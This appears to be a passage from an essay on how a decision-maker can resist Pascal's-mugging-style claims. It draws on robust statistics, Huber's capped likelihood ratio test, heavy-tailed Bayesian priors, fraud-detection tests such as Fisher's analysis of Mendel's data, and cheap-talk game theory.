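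The median resists corrupt reports well in this model. Suppose that honest reports follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that 10% of all reports are corrupt and enormous. Half of all the reports lie below the median, and all of those are honest. They make up 50 of every 90 honest reports, so the median falls at the 55.6th percentile of the honest reports instead of the 50th. That is 0.14 standard deviations too high, however enormous the corrupt reports are. If 40% of reports are corrupt, the error is 0.97 standard deviations. At 50%, no honest reports lie above the median, so the corrupt ones can make it arbitrarily large.

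An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that someone must corrupt to push the estimate as far as he likes. For the median it is one half. For the mean, a single report is enough, whatever the size of the sample. The trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the reports at each end and averages the rest, lies between them. If the decision-maker discards the top five and the bottom five of her 100 reports, five corrupt reports cannot push the average arbitrarily far, but six can.

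A related property is bounded influence, which *High-dimensional robust precision matrix estimation* (2015) defines to mean that a little contamination can shift an estimator only by a limited amount, wherever the corrupt points lie. One false report of size x moves the mean of 100 reports by about x/100, which grows without limit as x grows, but it moves the median at most to a neighbouring value.

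Robust statistics could not have protected Pascal, because the mugger's promise was the only report he had. With a single report, one false claim is enough to corrupt the estimate. To use any of these methods, he would have needed a record of what other strangers had promised and delivered. He would also have had to count people instead of reports, since a mugger who can file 50 of 100 reports controls the median.

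### Capping what each observation can prove

Often the decision-maker wants to choose between two hypotheses rather than estimate a number. The usual method multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the observations. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, pointed out that a single ratio close to zero or infinity can overturn the result. He proposed setting a lower and an upper limit and replacing any ratio outside them with the nearer limit before multiplying.

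For example, suppose a decision-maker is reading a claimant's record to decide whether he is genuine or a crook, and she thinks up to 5% of the entries may be forged.

| Entry in the record | How often, if genuine | How often, if a crook | Likelihood ratio | Ratio after capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise broken | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary promise kept | 79% | Just under 20% | 3.95 | 3.17 |
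| Spectacular promise kept | 1% | 0.000001% | 1,000,000 | 3.17 |

Without caps, one spectacular entry multiplies the odds that he is genuine by a million. Caps reduce the number of broken promises needed to cancel that entry from ten to one.

The caps are calculated from the most damaging forgery. If the man is a crook, 76% of his record is honest entries for broken promises and 19% is honest entries for kept ones. He uses the other 5% to forge kept promises, which raises their share to 24%. If he is genuine and an enemy is doing the forging, the enemy adds broken promises, and the share of kept ones falls to 76%. A kept promise is then 76/24, or 3.17, times as probable if the man is genuine. The crook spreads his forgeries so that ordinary and spectacular entries both have this ratio. He fakes enough spectacular entries to make up 0.3% of his record, compared with 0.95% of the genuine man's.

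Huber proved that the capped test is the minimax choice, meaning that no other test has a smaller worst-case error. The proof has two parts:

- Statisticians call these two forged records the least favourable pair. If they are what she faces, the best possible test multiplies their likelihood ratios, and those are exactly the capped ratios. So no test can guarantee a lower error than the capped test has against this pair.
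- The capped test does no worse against any other forgery. The crook controls only 5% of the entries, no entry can count for more than 3.17 in his favour, and in the least favourable pair he is already getting that much from all of his 5%. The error against the pair is therefore the worst that can happen.

*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) explains why the argument extends from one observation to any number of them. If a forgery cannot make any single capped ratio tend higher than it does under the least favourable pair, it cannot make the product of those ratios tend higher either.

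The caps depend on ε, the amount of forgery she expects. When ε is zero they disappear, as *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) notes, and the test becomes the ordinary one. As ε rises the caps move toward 1, and in this example they meet there when ε is 37.5%. At that level a crook can make his record look exactly like that of an honest man whose enemies have tampered with it, so the record can't help her tell the two apart.

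She therefore has to know ε, and a claimant has no reason to tell her. Vallinayagam and colleagues show that, for some pairs of hypotheses with only three possible outcomes, a very slight overestimate of ε greatly increases the number of observations she needs, and that a very slight underestimate can make the test no better than tossing a coin. In the worst case, the probabilities of the test's two kinds of error then add up to 1 as the data grow. These cases are specially constructed, but it is safer to guess high and gather more data.

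### Corruption chosen in advance, and corruption chosen after reading the data

Huber's Q is fixed before any data exist, but a forger might read the honest data before deciding what to change. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) compares an oblivious adversary, who must choose his corruptions in advance, with an adaptive one, who sees every observation and then alters a share ε of them.

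An oblivious adversary may know the statistician's method. Bostrom's mugger names his figure after hearing Pascal's odds, but he is still oblivious because the odds are part of Pascal's method, not his data. An adaptive mugger would also have searched the record of past offers and removed the entries that most hurt his case.

How much this extra power matters depends on the problem. It changes the number of observations needed to estimate the mean of a normal distribution in many dimensions by at most a constant factor. For choosing between two fully specified hypotheses, Vallinayagam and colleagues find that an adaptive adversary can do no more harm than an oblivious one that controls a slightly larger share of the data.

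For testing whether a mean is zero, however, Canonne and colleagues proved that an adaptive adversary is strictly harder to resist than an oblivious one. In many dimensions, the simple test adds up the observations and checks whether the total is far from zero. One corrupt observation can make it give the wrong answer, even after the statistician has thrown out the obvious outliers. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) summarizes the result as showing that a test that needs n observations against an oblivious adversary can need about n^(4/3) against an adaptive one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 1,000 observations become 10,000.

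Blanc and Valiant give a second case, in which the adversary can only delete data. A source draws values with equal probability from an unknown subset of a million values, and the task is to estimate the subset's size. If the adversary must choose his deletions before seeing the data, about a thousand observations are enough, because the size can be estimated from the number of repeats. If he sees the data first, he can delete the repeats, and the task then takes about a million observations.

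Their main theorem shows that any method that works against an oblivious adversary also works against the adaptive one if the statistician collects a much larger sample and runs the method on a random part of it. The adversary can see the whole sample, but he can't know which entries she will use. The proof requires a sample of order n⁴, multiplied by further factors for precision and for the number of changes he can make to each entry. A method that needs 100 reports would require roughly 100 million, so the theorem is of little practical use to someone with a short list of past offers. The guarantee does not hold if the number of possible values is infinite. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) shows that a learner can succeed against every oblivious adversary who adds data and still fail against an adaptive one.

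### How close a robust estimate of the mean can get

Expected utility is a mean, so a decision-maker who wants to maximise it needs more than the median. Under mild assumptions the trimmed mean does as well as any estimator can. According to *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (2019), if the honest data have standard deviation σ and she has N observations, a version of it is off by at most

c × σ × (√ε + √(log(1/δ)/N)),

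except with probability δ, where c is a constant. The second term shrinks as she collects more data, but the first does not.

A short calculation shows where √ε comes from. An honest source with standard deviation σ might produce, in a share ε of cases, values about σ/√ε away from the rest. These values add ε × σ²/ε = σ² to the variance, which is consistent with what she has assumed, and they shift the mean by ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε. A forger who controls a share ε of the data can add or remove such values. She can't tell whether he has done so, and her estimate must be wrong by about σ√ε in one case or the other.

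If she can assume that honest payoffs have thinner tails (values far from the centre are rarer), the forger can distort her estimate less. The table gives the error that remains even with unlimited data, in units of the honest data's spread and ignoring constant factors.

| What she assumes about honest payoffs | Error that more data cannot remove | With 1% contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with known spread | ε | 0.01 |
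| Tails no heavier than a normal's | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 |
| Finite variance | √ε | 0.10 |
| Variance may be infinite, but payoffs raised to the power 1.1 have a finite average | ε^(1/11) | 0.66 |

The first rate appears in *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020). The last rate follows from the same calculation as before, with the power 1.1 in place of 2, and *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) describes an optimality result for such distributions. Every row requires some limit on the tail of the honest reports. If the decision-maker accepts the mugger's claim that genuine payoffs have no such limit, the theory gives her no bound.

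### Which tail is heavier

A Bayesian decision-maker uses Bayes' theorem to determine how much of a report to believe, given her prior for the payoff and a distribution for the report's error, so she doesn't need to trim anything. Bruno de Finetti first described how this can lead her to reject an outlier, and Philip Dawid studied in 1973 what happens as the reported value grows without limit. The result depends on which of her two distributions has the heavier tail.

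In the simplest case, the decision-maker expects a payoff of around 0, give or take 1, before she sees the report. The report x is the true payoff plus an error, which is also around 0, give or take 1. Her prior and the error distribution are each either normal or Cauchy. The Cauchy is also bell-shaped, but its density falls only with the inverse square of the distance from the centre. Ten units from the centre, a Cauchy density is about a hundredth of its peak, while a normal density is about 2 × 10⁻²² of its peak. Suppose x is 1,000.

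- **Normal prior, normal error.** Her new average for the payoff is x/2, or 500. She splits the difference, however wild the report. Holden Karnofsky has used this formula to discount estimates of what charities achieve.
- **Normal prior, Cauchy error.** An error of 1,000 is now far easier to believe than a payoff of 1,000, so she puts the report down to error. Her average is about 2/x, or 0.002. It is not quite zero, because a slightly larger payoff would need a slightly smaller error. That tilts her beliefs upwards by a factor of about 1 + 2θ/x for a payoff of θ, and the tilt moves the average by 2/x.
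- **Cauchy prior, normal error.** Now the payoff is easier to believe than the error, and she accepts the report almost whole. Her average is about x − 2/x, or 999.998. The small correction is there because the prior still slopes gently downwards near 1,000.

In the second case, her average at first rises with the report, but beyond a certain point it falls back towards zero, so the claimant does best with a modest exaggeration.

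Her beliefs are strangest in the first case, where she becomes confident that the payoff is close to 500, although her prior put it near 0 and the report put it at 1,000. *Robustness to outliers in location–scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (2015) describes this as an undesirable compromise, in an area that no source of information supports. With heavy tails, her beliefs instead end up close to the source with the lighter tail.

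O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review results of this kind for models ranging from a single observation to many parameters. They warn that the theory falls far short of covering models as complex as those routinely used.

A prior that discounts extreme reports also discounts those that are true. Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, reanalyze well-known data on 18 baseball players in the 1970 season. Roberto Clemente had a batting average of 0.400 after his first 45 at-bats, while the average over all the players was 0.265. The usual method, with a normal prior and normal errors, pulls every player's estimate towards the overall average by the same proportion. It predicted 0.290 for Clemente, who went on to hit 0.346. Pericchi and Perez recommend heavier-tailed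 priors, which pull ordinary players' estimates in about as much but leave those of exceptional players closer to their own records. Their case is good, but Clemente is weak evidence for it, because the standard prediction was 0.056 too low and his early average was 0.054 too high.

Whether Pascal should trust his prior or the mugger's promise depends on which has the heavier tail. Cook, writing about priors for clinical trials, suggests letting the prior dominate when it comes from well-understood physical principles, and letting the data dominate when the prior comes from vague beliefs. This advice favors the mugger, because Pascal's prior about magical powers is vague. A better reason to doubt the mugger is that the error in a stranger's promise has a very heavy tail, since a liar can easily add another zero. The error in a batting average over 45 turns at bat is limited.

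A payoff-discounting prior therefore doesn't protect the decision-maker on its own. The prior 1/(N × (N + 1)) from the previous section has a tail like a Cauchy's, so if she combines it with a normal error distribution, she will believe the mugger almost completely. She needs an error distribution with a similarly heavy tail. Unfortunately, as Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi observe, prior information may be substantial about a distribution's centre and spread but is very weak about its tails.

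### Belief is capped, but the payoff is not

Huber's test limits how far a claim can raise a probability by capping the strength of the evidence, but Bostrom's mugger can still choose the size of the payoff he promises. Even if Pascal gives the mugger's words a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so that they don't change his probability, the offer is still worth 100 Utils to him.

The tail argument does better, because it estimates the payoff. With a normal prior and a Cauchy error, the average is 2/x, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger x. But a prior with a lighter tail than the errors isn't enough to guarantee this. Suppose that errors fall like 1/x² and the prior for payoffs falls a little faster, like 1/x^2.5. The probability that the report is true then falls like 1/√x. Ignoring constants, it is about 1 in 1,000 for a report of a million and about 1 in a million for a report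 of a trillion. She becomes more certain that the claimant is lying, but the probability times the payoff rises from about 1,000 to about a million, so the offer keeps getting better. For the product to shrink, the prior has to fall faster than 1/x³, a full power of x faster than the errors, which is the 1/N threshold from the previous section.

Trimming protects her from a false report of any size, but it also discards true reports that are just as extreme. Suppose that 1% of offers pay 1,000,000 and the rest pay 1. The average offer is worth about 10,001, but the median is 1, so the median misses 99.99% of the value. A decision-maker who relies on the median will refuse to pay 100 for an offer worth about a hundred times as much on average.

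A more sophisticated estimator would not help her. In this population the standard deviation is about 99,500, so with 1% contamination the unavoidable error σ√ε is about 9,950, nearly as large as the mean. The error is unavoidable because ninety-nine reports of 1 and one report of 1,000,000 could arise either because 1% of offers are windfalls or because there are no windfalls and 1% of reports are lies.

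She can find out only by investigating the hundredth report. In the abstract of his 1965 paper, Huber says that a small minority of observations should never override the majority, but adds that the discordant minority might be a prime source of information for improving the model.

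## Evidence that fits too well

A trimmed mean or a capped likelihood ratio protects the decision-maker from reports that are far from the rest, but not from a forger whose reports agree with each other and with what she expects. She may still catch him, because honest observations contain noise and his may contain too little. To test for this, she adds the hypothesis that the source is fabricated or biased and checks whether the data are more probable under it than under honest noise.

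### Mendel's peas

The monk Gregor Mendel founded genetics with his pea-breeding experiments, published in 1866. In one experiment, his theory predicted that three quarters of the seeds would be round and one quarter wrinkled. That meant 5,493 round seeds out of 7,324, and he counted 5,474. In *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?* (1936), the statistician Ronald Fisher asked whether Mendel's counts, taken together, were closer to the predictions than would be expected by chance.

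Fisher measured the fit with the chi-squared statistic. For each category, one takes the difference between the observed and the expected count, squares it, and divides by the expected count. The sum over all categories is chi-squared. Mendel's seed count misses by 19 in both categories, so it gives 361/5,493 + 361/1,831, or 0.26. If the theory is right and the counts are honest, chi-squared averages 1 for every degree of freedom, meaning every count that is free to vary. (Here there is one, because the number of round seeds fixes the number of wrinkled ones.)

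Mendel's experiments have 84 degrees of freedom, so their total chi-square should be about 84, give or take 13. Fisher got 41.6. He put the probability of a larger total at 0.99993, which means only 7 in 100,000 honest repetitions of all Mendel's experiments would fit the expected ratios this closely. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, simulated the experiments a million times and estimated the figure at 2 in 100,000.

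Statisticians normally worry about a large chi-squared, which suggests that the theory is wrong. Error Statistics' *Who ya gonna call for statistical Fraudbusting?* (2014) quotes Richard Gill, who explains that Fisher's test instead looks for an unusually small chi-squared and combines many independent experiments. Combining them matters because no single experiment is very remarkable. The largest, which followed three traits at once, has a chi-squared of 15.3 on 26 degrees of freedom, and an honest experimenter would get a fit at least that close about once in twenty tries.

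A low chi-square total is suspicious only because some other hypothesis predicts it. Fisher reasoned that invented counts tend to lie too close to the expected ones because most people underestimate how often chance produces large deviations.

Fisher also found counts that fit the wrong prediction. To learn whether a plant was pure-bred, Mendel grew ten of its offspring and looked for any that showed the recessive trait. Each offspring of a mixed plant has a 75% chance of not showing it, so 5.6% of the time (0.75¹⁰) none of the ten will, and Mendel would have recorded the mixed plant as pure. He expected 200 pure plants out of 600 and reported 201, but allowing for these mistakes, he should have expected about 222. The counts in the three-trait experiment also fit the uncorrected prediction, and Fisher estimated that chance would produce the combined discrepancy once in 444 trials. He suggested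 that an assistant might have deceived Mendel. Anyone altering the counts to please Mendel would have aimed for the 200 he expected.

### Explanations short of fraud

The chi-squared total is strong evidence against honest and complete reporting, but much weaker evidence about what happened instead. Pires and Branco propose that Mendel repeated any experiment whose fit was among the worst fifth and published the better of the two results. Under this model, a total as low as his has a probability of about 34%, some 17,000 times its probability under honest, complete reporting. That ratio overstates the support for the model, because Pires and Branco estimated the fraction of one fifth from the same data, but even if he repeated only the worst 9%, the ratio is about 700.

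Mendel mentioned experiments whose results he left out, but the one time he says he repeated an experiment because of a poor fit, he gives both results. The model also assumes that 200 is the correct expectation for the pure plants, so it doesn't explain why his results fit the wrong number.

Radick (2022), in *Mendel the fraud?*, traces the suspicion back before Fisher to the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon, who wrote in 1901 that Mendel was "either a black liar, or a wonderful man". Weldon pointed out that real peas vary by degrees, while Mendel sorted them into only two categories. Someone who has a ratio in mind can unintentionally sort doubtful peas to fit it. Fisher knew this but objected that it could not explain the experiments in which Mendel classified whole plants. According to Radick, the consensus is that the data are improbably good but that this alone is not evidence of fraud.

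Ellis, Hofer and colleagues (2019), in *Mendel's pea crosses*, argue that the close fit of Mendel's results needs no special explanation. They suggest that Mendel may have scored two traits on the same plants, in which case Fisher should not have added the results as if they were independent. They doubt that Mendel grew exactly ten offspring every time, since some seeds fail. They also restore four plants that earlier analyses left out, which raises the chi-squared total to about 86 or 91, depending on the method, for 88 ratios.

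The last argument is weak. Those four plants contribute about 41 of the total, and Mendel had picked them as examples of extreme results. Without them, the other 84 ratios total 48.9. Ellis and colleagues see the objection and also examine 64 ratios with no individual plants among them. They find no significant departure from the expected distribution, though Fisher's table gives a total of only 29 on the corresponding 64 degrees of freedom. Failed seeds don't help Mendel much either, because with fewer than ten offspring he would have misclassified more plants, unless he sowed spares.

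### When more witnesses prove less

Fisher never said how probable tampering was to begin with. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) give a figure in *Too good to be true*, using a model of police line-ups. Each witness looks at six people, one of whom is the suspect. In an experiment they draw on, witnesses picked out the culprit 52% of the time when he was present, and 80% picked somebody when he was absent. So in a fair line-up a witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13.3% of the time (80% divided by six).

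Now suppose a few line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out or an officer gives a hint. In a biased line-up, each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. The table shows the probability of guilt after every witness has picked the suspect, starting from 50%.

| Witnesses, all agreeing | No bias possible | 1 line-up in 10,000 biased | 1 line-up in 100 biased |
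|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 79% |
| 2 | 94% | 94% | 91% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 97.7% | 59% |
| 20 | Practically 100% | 54% | 50% |

If 1% of line-ups are biased, the probability of guilt is highest when three witnesses agree, and it never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten agreeing witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

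If the line-up is fair, each witness who picks the suspect multiplies the odds of guilt over innocence by 3.9 (52/13.3). But each pick also multiplies the odds of a biased line-up over a fair one with a guilty suspect by 1.73 (90/52). If the odds of bias start at 1 to 99, nine unanimous witnesses are enough to make bias the best explanation of their agreement. In a biased line-up, their choices carry no information about the suspect.

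Some disagreement among witnesses therefore helps the prosecution. If there is a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, the probability of guilt is 59% when all ten witnesses identify the suspect, 82% when nine do, and 99.5% when seven do, because a biased line-up would rarely produce three dissenters. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule under which the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, acquitted a defendant in a capital case if all 23 judges condemned him. They admit that the model fits this case only roughly, because the judges talked to one another and so did not vote independently.

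The curve falls to 50% but not below it. In this model, a biased line-up is equally likely for guilty and innocent suspects, so discovering the bias only returns the decision-maker to her initial 50%. If bias were more common for one kind of suspect, the curve would level off at a different probability. Gunn and colleagues illustrate this with Roman pots, using a contaminated clay test that gives the result "British" for nearly every pot. If 80% of the contaminated pots really are British, the probability that a pot is British settles at 80%.

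A hidden fault also limits what repetition can prove. Cryptographers check whether a large number is prime by repeating a test that wrongly passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time. In theory, 64 rounds cut the chance of error to at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. But Gunn and colleagues estimate a chance of about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ per month that a memory error in a computer without error correction will make the program pass every number. After about 21 rounds, this fault is the larger risk, and further rounds barely reduce the overall chance of error.

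### Forensic tests on published research

Simonsohn (2012), in *Just post it*, describes two cases of fabrication in psychology that he detected from the means and standard deviations in published papers. One sign was that the standard deviations were too similar. If an experiment has several groups of 15 people, all equally varied in reality, chance alone will make the groups' standard deviations differ by something like 19%. A researcher who invents the numbers may remember to vary the means but give every group nearly the same spread. Simonsohn then obtained the raw data, which let him rule out innocent causes such as reporting errors and oddly shaped distributions. One of the two psychologists, Dirk Smeesters, resigned after an investigation found evidence of misconduct in two of his papers, according to Akst, in *Another Victim of Suspicious Data*.

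Medical trials allow a similar check. Researchers assign patients to groups at random, so the groups' average ages and weights should differ slightly before treatment starts. The anaesthetist John Carlisle found too little difference in trials by Yoshitaka Fujii, and journals eventually retracted 183 of Fujii's papers. In 2017 Carlisle extended the check to 5,087 trials. He flagged a large Spanish study of the Mediterranean diet, and its researchers then discovered that they had not randomised some of the participants individually. The anomaly was real, but nobody had made up any data. Related measurements can also raise a false alarm. Taller people tend to weigh more, so groups that happen to match closely on height will probably match on weight too, and a test that treats the two as independent counts the same coincidence twice.

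The GRIM test, devised by Nick Brown and James Heathers, checks whether a reported average is possible, using only arithmetic and no probability. If 25 people each give a whole-number answer, their average must be a multiple of 0.04, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. The test doesn't work with 100 people or more, because any average with two decimals is then possible. An impossible average may have an innocent cause, such as a typing error or a skipped question.

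Researchers also dispute what to conclude when too many of a paper's experiments succeed. A test by Francis gave a probability of 0.011 for one paper's run of significant results. Replication Index, a blog on the reliability of psychology, notes that this makes the pattern improbable under the test's assumptions but does not establish questionable research practices. Screening 10,000 honest papers at that level would flag about 110 of them. This is why *Just post it*, a summary of Simonsohn's paper by the research-transparency group BITSS, lists safeguards: comparing the suspect study with similar ones by other people, examining the raw data, and giving the authors time to answer before telling anyone else.

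### The forger who knows the test

Fisher wrote that fictitious data can seldom survive careful scrutiny. He was thinking of a forger who makes up numbers by intuition. A forger who has read Fisher can have a computer simulate 7,324 seeds, each with a three-quarters chance of being round. The simulated counts have the same distribution that real counts would have if the theory were true, so no goodness-of-fit test can distinguish them.

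A forger has to get every feature of the data right, including those he hasn't thought of. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, describes a dataset in which people's ratings of shame and embarrassment were negatively correlated (−0.27). In real ratings, people who report more of one also report more of the other. Raw data contain many such relationships, which makes them harder to fake than a table of averages. But once an investigator publishes a test, the next forger can run it on his own data before presenting them.

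The line-up model illustrates how much a careful forger gains. Suppose that 1% of line-ups are rigged so that witnesses pick the suspect 52% of the time even if he is innocent. An innocent man in a rigged line-up then looks exactly like a guilty man in a fair one. If witnesses keep picking the suspect at the 52% rate the decision-maker expects for a guilty man, her estimate of the probability that he is guilty climbs to 99% and stays there. She no longer sees the suspicious unanimity that would have warned her. More witnesses can't reduce the remaining 1%, because it is her estimate of how often rigging happens. The tests still limit the forger, who can't risk looking any better than an honest source would.

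### Suspicion needs a model of the faking

Bostrom's mugger offers Pascal no data to check for fit, but another claimant might bring a file of testimonials. Suppose one claimant in 1,000 is genuine, and each former client of a genuine claimant has a 52% chance of praising him. For an impostor's client the chance is 13.3%, or 90% if the impostor is among the 1% who bribe their clients. Genuine claimants never bribe anyone.

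The decision-maker starts with a 0.1% probability that the claimant is genuine. This rises to 1.4% after three clients praise the claimant, but drops to 0.6% after five have done so and 0.04% after ten. Unlike the line-up curve, this one falls below its starting point, because here only impostors bribe their clients. If genuine claimants did so just as often, ten glowing testimonials would leave her a little above 0.1%.

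The decision-maker has to say in advance how often people fake such evidence, who fakes it, and what the result looks like. Otherwise she could reject any strong evidence as "too good to be true", and a genuine claimant could never convince her.

*A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (Palonen, 2016) considers many witnesses who report a common event and one who reports an uncommon event. The agreement among the many suggests that witnesses rarely err, which makes the lone report more credible. In Palonen's model, the probability that the uncommon event happened approaches 50% as the number of ordinary reports grows. This result depends on the assumption that a false report of an uncommon event is no more likely than a false report of a common one. Palonen thinks it would be biased to assume otherwise without agreed grounds, but a witness who profits from the uncommon report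 gives such grounds.

The philosopher John Earman, whom Palonen discusses, illustrates the underlying point with a lottery. Suppose a witness is wrong 10% of the time and says that John Doe has won a lottery with a million tickets. If the witness's mistakes are spread evenly over all the ticket holders, he will hardly ever name Doe by mistake, so there is a 90% chance that Doe won. If instead Doe is paying him, so that all his false reports name Doe, the chance is about 1 in 110,000.

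## Asking why the offer is being made

Like the witness in John Doe's pay, Pascal's mugger has a stake in what he says. He wants the wallet, and he named 1,000 quadrillion happy days because that was more than enough to get it. The decision-maker can therefore defend herself by asking who would make such a claim and what they would gain if she believed it. She doesn't need a theory of magic or a view about the size of the universe to do this.

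### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and a company called Rayco, which thinks the two equally likely. Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one. If Sally would prefer the demanding job when her ability is high and the undemanding one when it is low, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe her.

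Now suppose the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. If Rayco believed her, she would claim high ability in either case, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. It keeps its original 50–50 estimate and gives her the undemanding job. On Farrell and Rabin's figures, that job is worth 1.5 to Rayco on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one.

Partial honesty is possible when Sally wants to exaggerate only a little. Wolitzky (2024) sets out the standard model, by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in *Lecture 4*, notes for an MIT course. Suppose ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Sally wants Rayco to overestimate hers by 0.1. Rayco can't trust an exact figure, because she would inflate it. But it can trust her to say whether she is above or below 0.3, and will then estimate her ability at 0.65 or 0.15. If her ability is 0.2, she wants Rayco to think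 it is 0.3. An estimate of 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65, so she tells the truth. If she wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, nothing she says is credible.

No lie is too big for the mugger. He wants the wallet whether or not he has magical powers, which puts him in the same position as the Sally who always wants the better-paid job. Wolitzky lists this among the cases where no equilibrium is informative. (In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour.)

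Such a claimant can still be believed about matters that don't affect whether he gets paid. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and the buyer will buy at most one. The buyer ignores the seller if he praises both, but can believe him about which is better, because the seller earns the same from either sale. This advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

According to Farrell and Rabin, people start from the usual meaning of what they hear and then ask questions such as "Why would she want me to think that?" Pascal questions the mugger's powers and arithmetic but never asks why the mugger chose the number.

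### How much a bare request can prove

The decision-maker can't be certain that every claimant is just after her money, so a claim might still count as some evidence. *Pascal’s mugging and Bayes*, an online post, uses Bayes' theorem to limit how much. If giving this stranger $1,000 really would save N beings, the probability that he asks for it is at most 1. Hearing the request therefore multiplies her probability that the claim is true by at most 1 divided by the chance of hearing it anyway. If one person in a hundred at a philosophy conference tries the trick, the factor is at most 100. If only one person in the world had ever thought of it, the factor would be at most a few billion, which is tiny compared with 3^^^3.

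The post combines this limit with a prior that always falls as N grows and so must eventually fall faster than 1/N. The expected number of beings saved is therefore close to zero for a large enough N, and multiplying it by 100 makes no difference.

Readers of the post found two weaknesses. A complexity penalty does not produce such a prior, because it favours round numbers like 3^^^3 over most of the numbers below them. The limit also depends on the chance of hearing that particular number. If the stranger names a random number with 40 digits, the chance of hearing it was about 1 in 10⁴⁰, so the request could in principle multiply her probability by 10⁴⁰. To know how much evidence the request provides, she has to compare how often honest people and liars name numbers of that size.

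### Where the liars go

A small model shows how this comparison might turn out. It is an illustration and does not come from the literature.

Strangers approach the decision-maker one at a time, each promising a payoff N for a price p. A share π are honest, meaning they state their true payoff and deliver it. The others deliver nothing and can name any number at no cost. She sees only the number, and she values every dollar equally.

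If the decision-maker pays for claims of a certain size, liars start to make claims of that size. Each new liar lowers the chance that such a claim is honest. An offer that costs p and promises N stops being worth more than its price when that chance falls to p/N, because its expected payoff is then p. At that point there are (N − p)/p liars for every honest claimant.

Liars need to do this at every size above p. (She refuses smaller offers anyway.) Adding up the liars required and comparing them with the liars available gives the condition. They can make every claim not worth paying for exactly when

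π × (the average of N − p among honest claimants, counting negative values as zero) ≤ (1 − π) × p.

The left side is what she would gain per approach from honest claimants if she paid everyone who promised more than p, and the right side is what she would lose to liars. So if paying everyone is a bad bet, liars can make paying any individual claim a bad bet too, and she can't tell from the amounts promised which claims are worth paying.

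Suppose the price is $5 and one claimant in a million is honest. Of the honest claimants, 90% can deliver $10, 9% can deliver $1,000 and 1% can deliver $1,000,000. The table shows the results for 100 million claimants, 100 of whom are honest.

| Payoff claimed | Honest claimants | Liars it takes to spoil the claim | Chance that the claim is then honest | What the offer is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
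| $10 | 90 | 90 | 1 in 2 | $5 |
| $1,000 | 9 | 1,791 | 1 in 200 | $5 |
| $1,000,000 | 1 | 199,999 | 1 in 200,000 | $5 |

This takes 201,880 liars, and there are nearly 100 million. Honest claimants' payoffs exceed the price by $10,094 on average. One millionth of that is about a cent, far less than the almost $5 on the other side of the condition. If all the remaining liars also claimed $1,000,000, that offer would be worth about a cent.

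The chance that a claim of N is honest is therefore at most p/N. This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N, as Hanson's leverage penalty does, but it follows from the liars' incentives alone. Because a liar can name one number as easily as another, the bound also covers a promise of unimaginable joy in a single afternoon, which the leverage penalty handles badly.

With so many liars, the decision-maker does best to refuse everyone, so the liars earn nothing. If asking takes them a little effort, some will give up. As they leave, claims become more credible, she becomes willing to pay again, and liars return. The number of liars settles at the level shown in the table, where each offer is worth exactly its price. She then pays just often enough to make lying worth the effort. If a liar values the effort of asking at five cents, she pays one time in a hundred.

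The result changes if more than about one claimant in 2,020 is honest. There are then too few liars to make every claim a bad bet, so the decision-maker should pay everyone who promises more than $5, even though she knows that most of them are lying.

### Honest payoffs with no average

The condition can't hold if the honest claimants' average payoff is infinite. Suppose half of them can deliver $10, a quarter $20, an eighth $40, and so on without limit. Each payoff size adds $5 to the average, so the average is infinite.

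However rare honest claimants are, there are never enough liars to make claims of every size not worth paying for. For every 1,000 honest claimants, that would take 500 liars making $10 claims, another 750 making $20 claims, another 875 making $40 claims, and close to 1,000 more for each larger size. If one claimant in a million is honest, the liars can cover about the first million sizes, up to a sum with some 300,000 digits. That is far short of a googolplex, which has a googol digits. If the liars move to larger claims, they leave smaller ones worth paying for.

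So the decision-maker still needs an assumption about the tail. This is easy to defend for ordinary money, since nobody can deliver more than all the money in the world, but for a claimant with magical powers it is the point in dispute. The prior 1/(N × (N + 1)) has an infinite average and fails the condition, although it looks safely steep. It is also not enough for her to think a finite average very likely, because if she gives the doubling pattern even one chance in a quadrillion, her overall average is infinite.

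### A policy of never giving in to threats

Unlike Pascal, the decision-maker in Yudkowsky's original version faces a threat to kill people, so she can commit in advance to ignoring all threats. *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* claims that this commitment makes the problem disappear. Suppose the stranger really can kill people, but he only wants $5 and would rather not go to the trouble of killing anyone. If he knows that she never pays, he gains nothing by threatening her and leaves her and his hostages alone, whereas knowing that she does pay would give him a reason to come back tomorrow.

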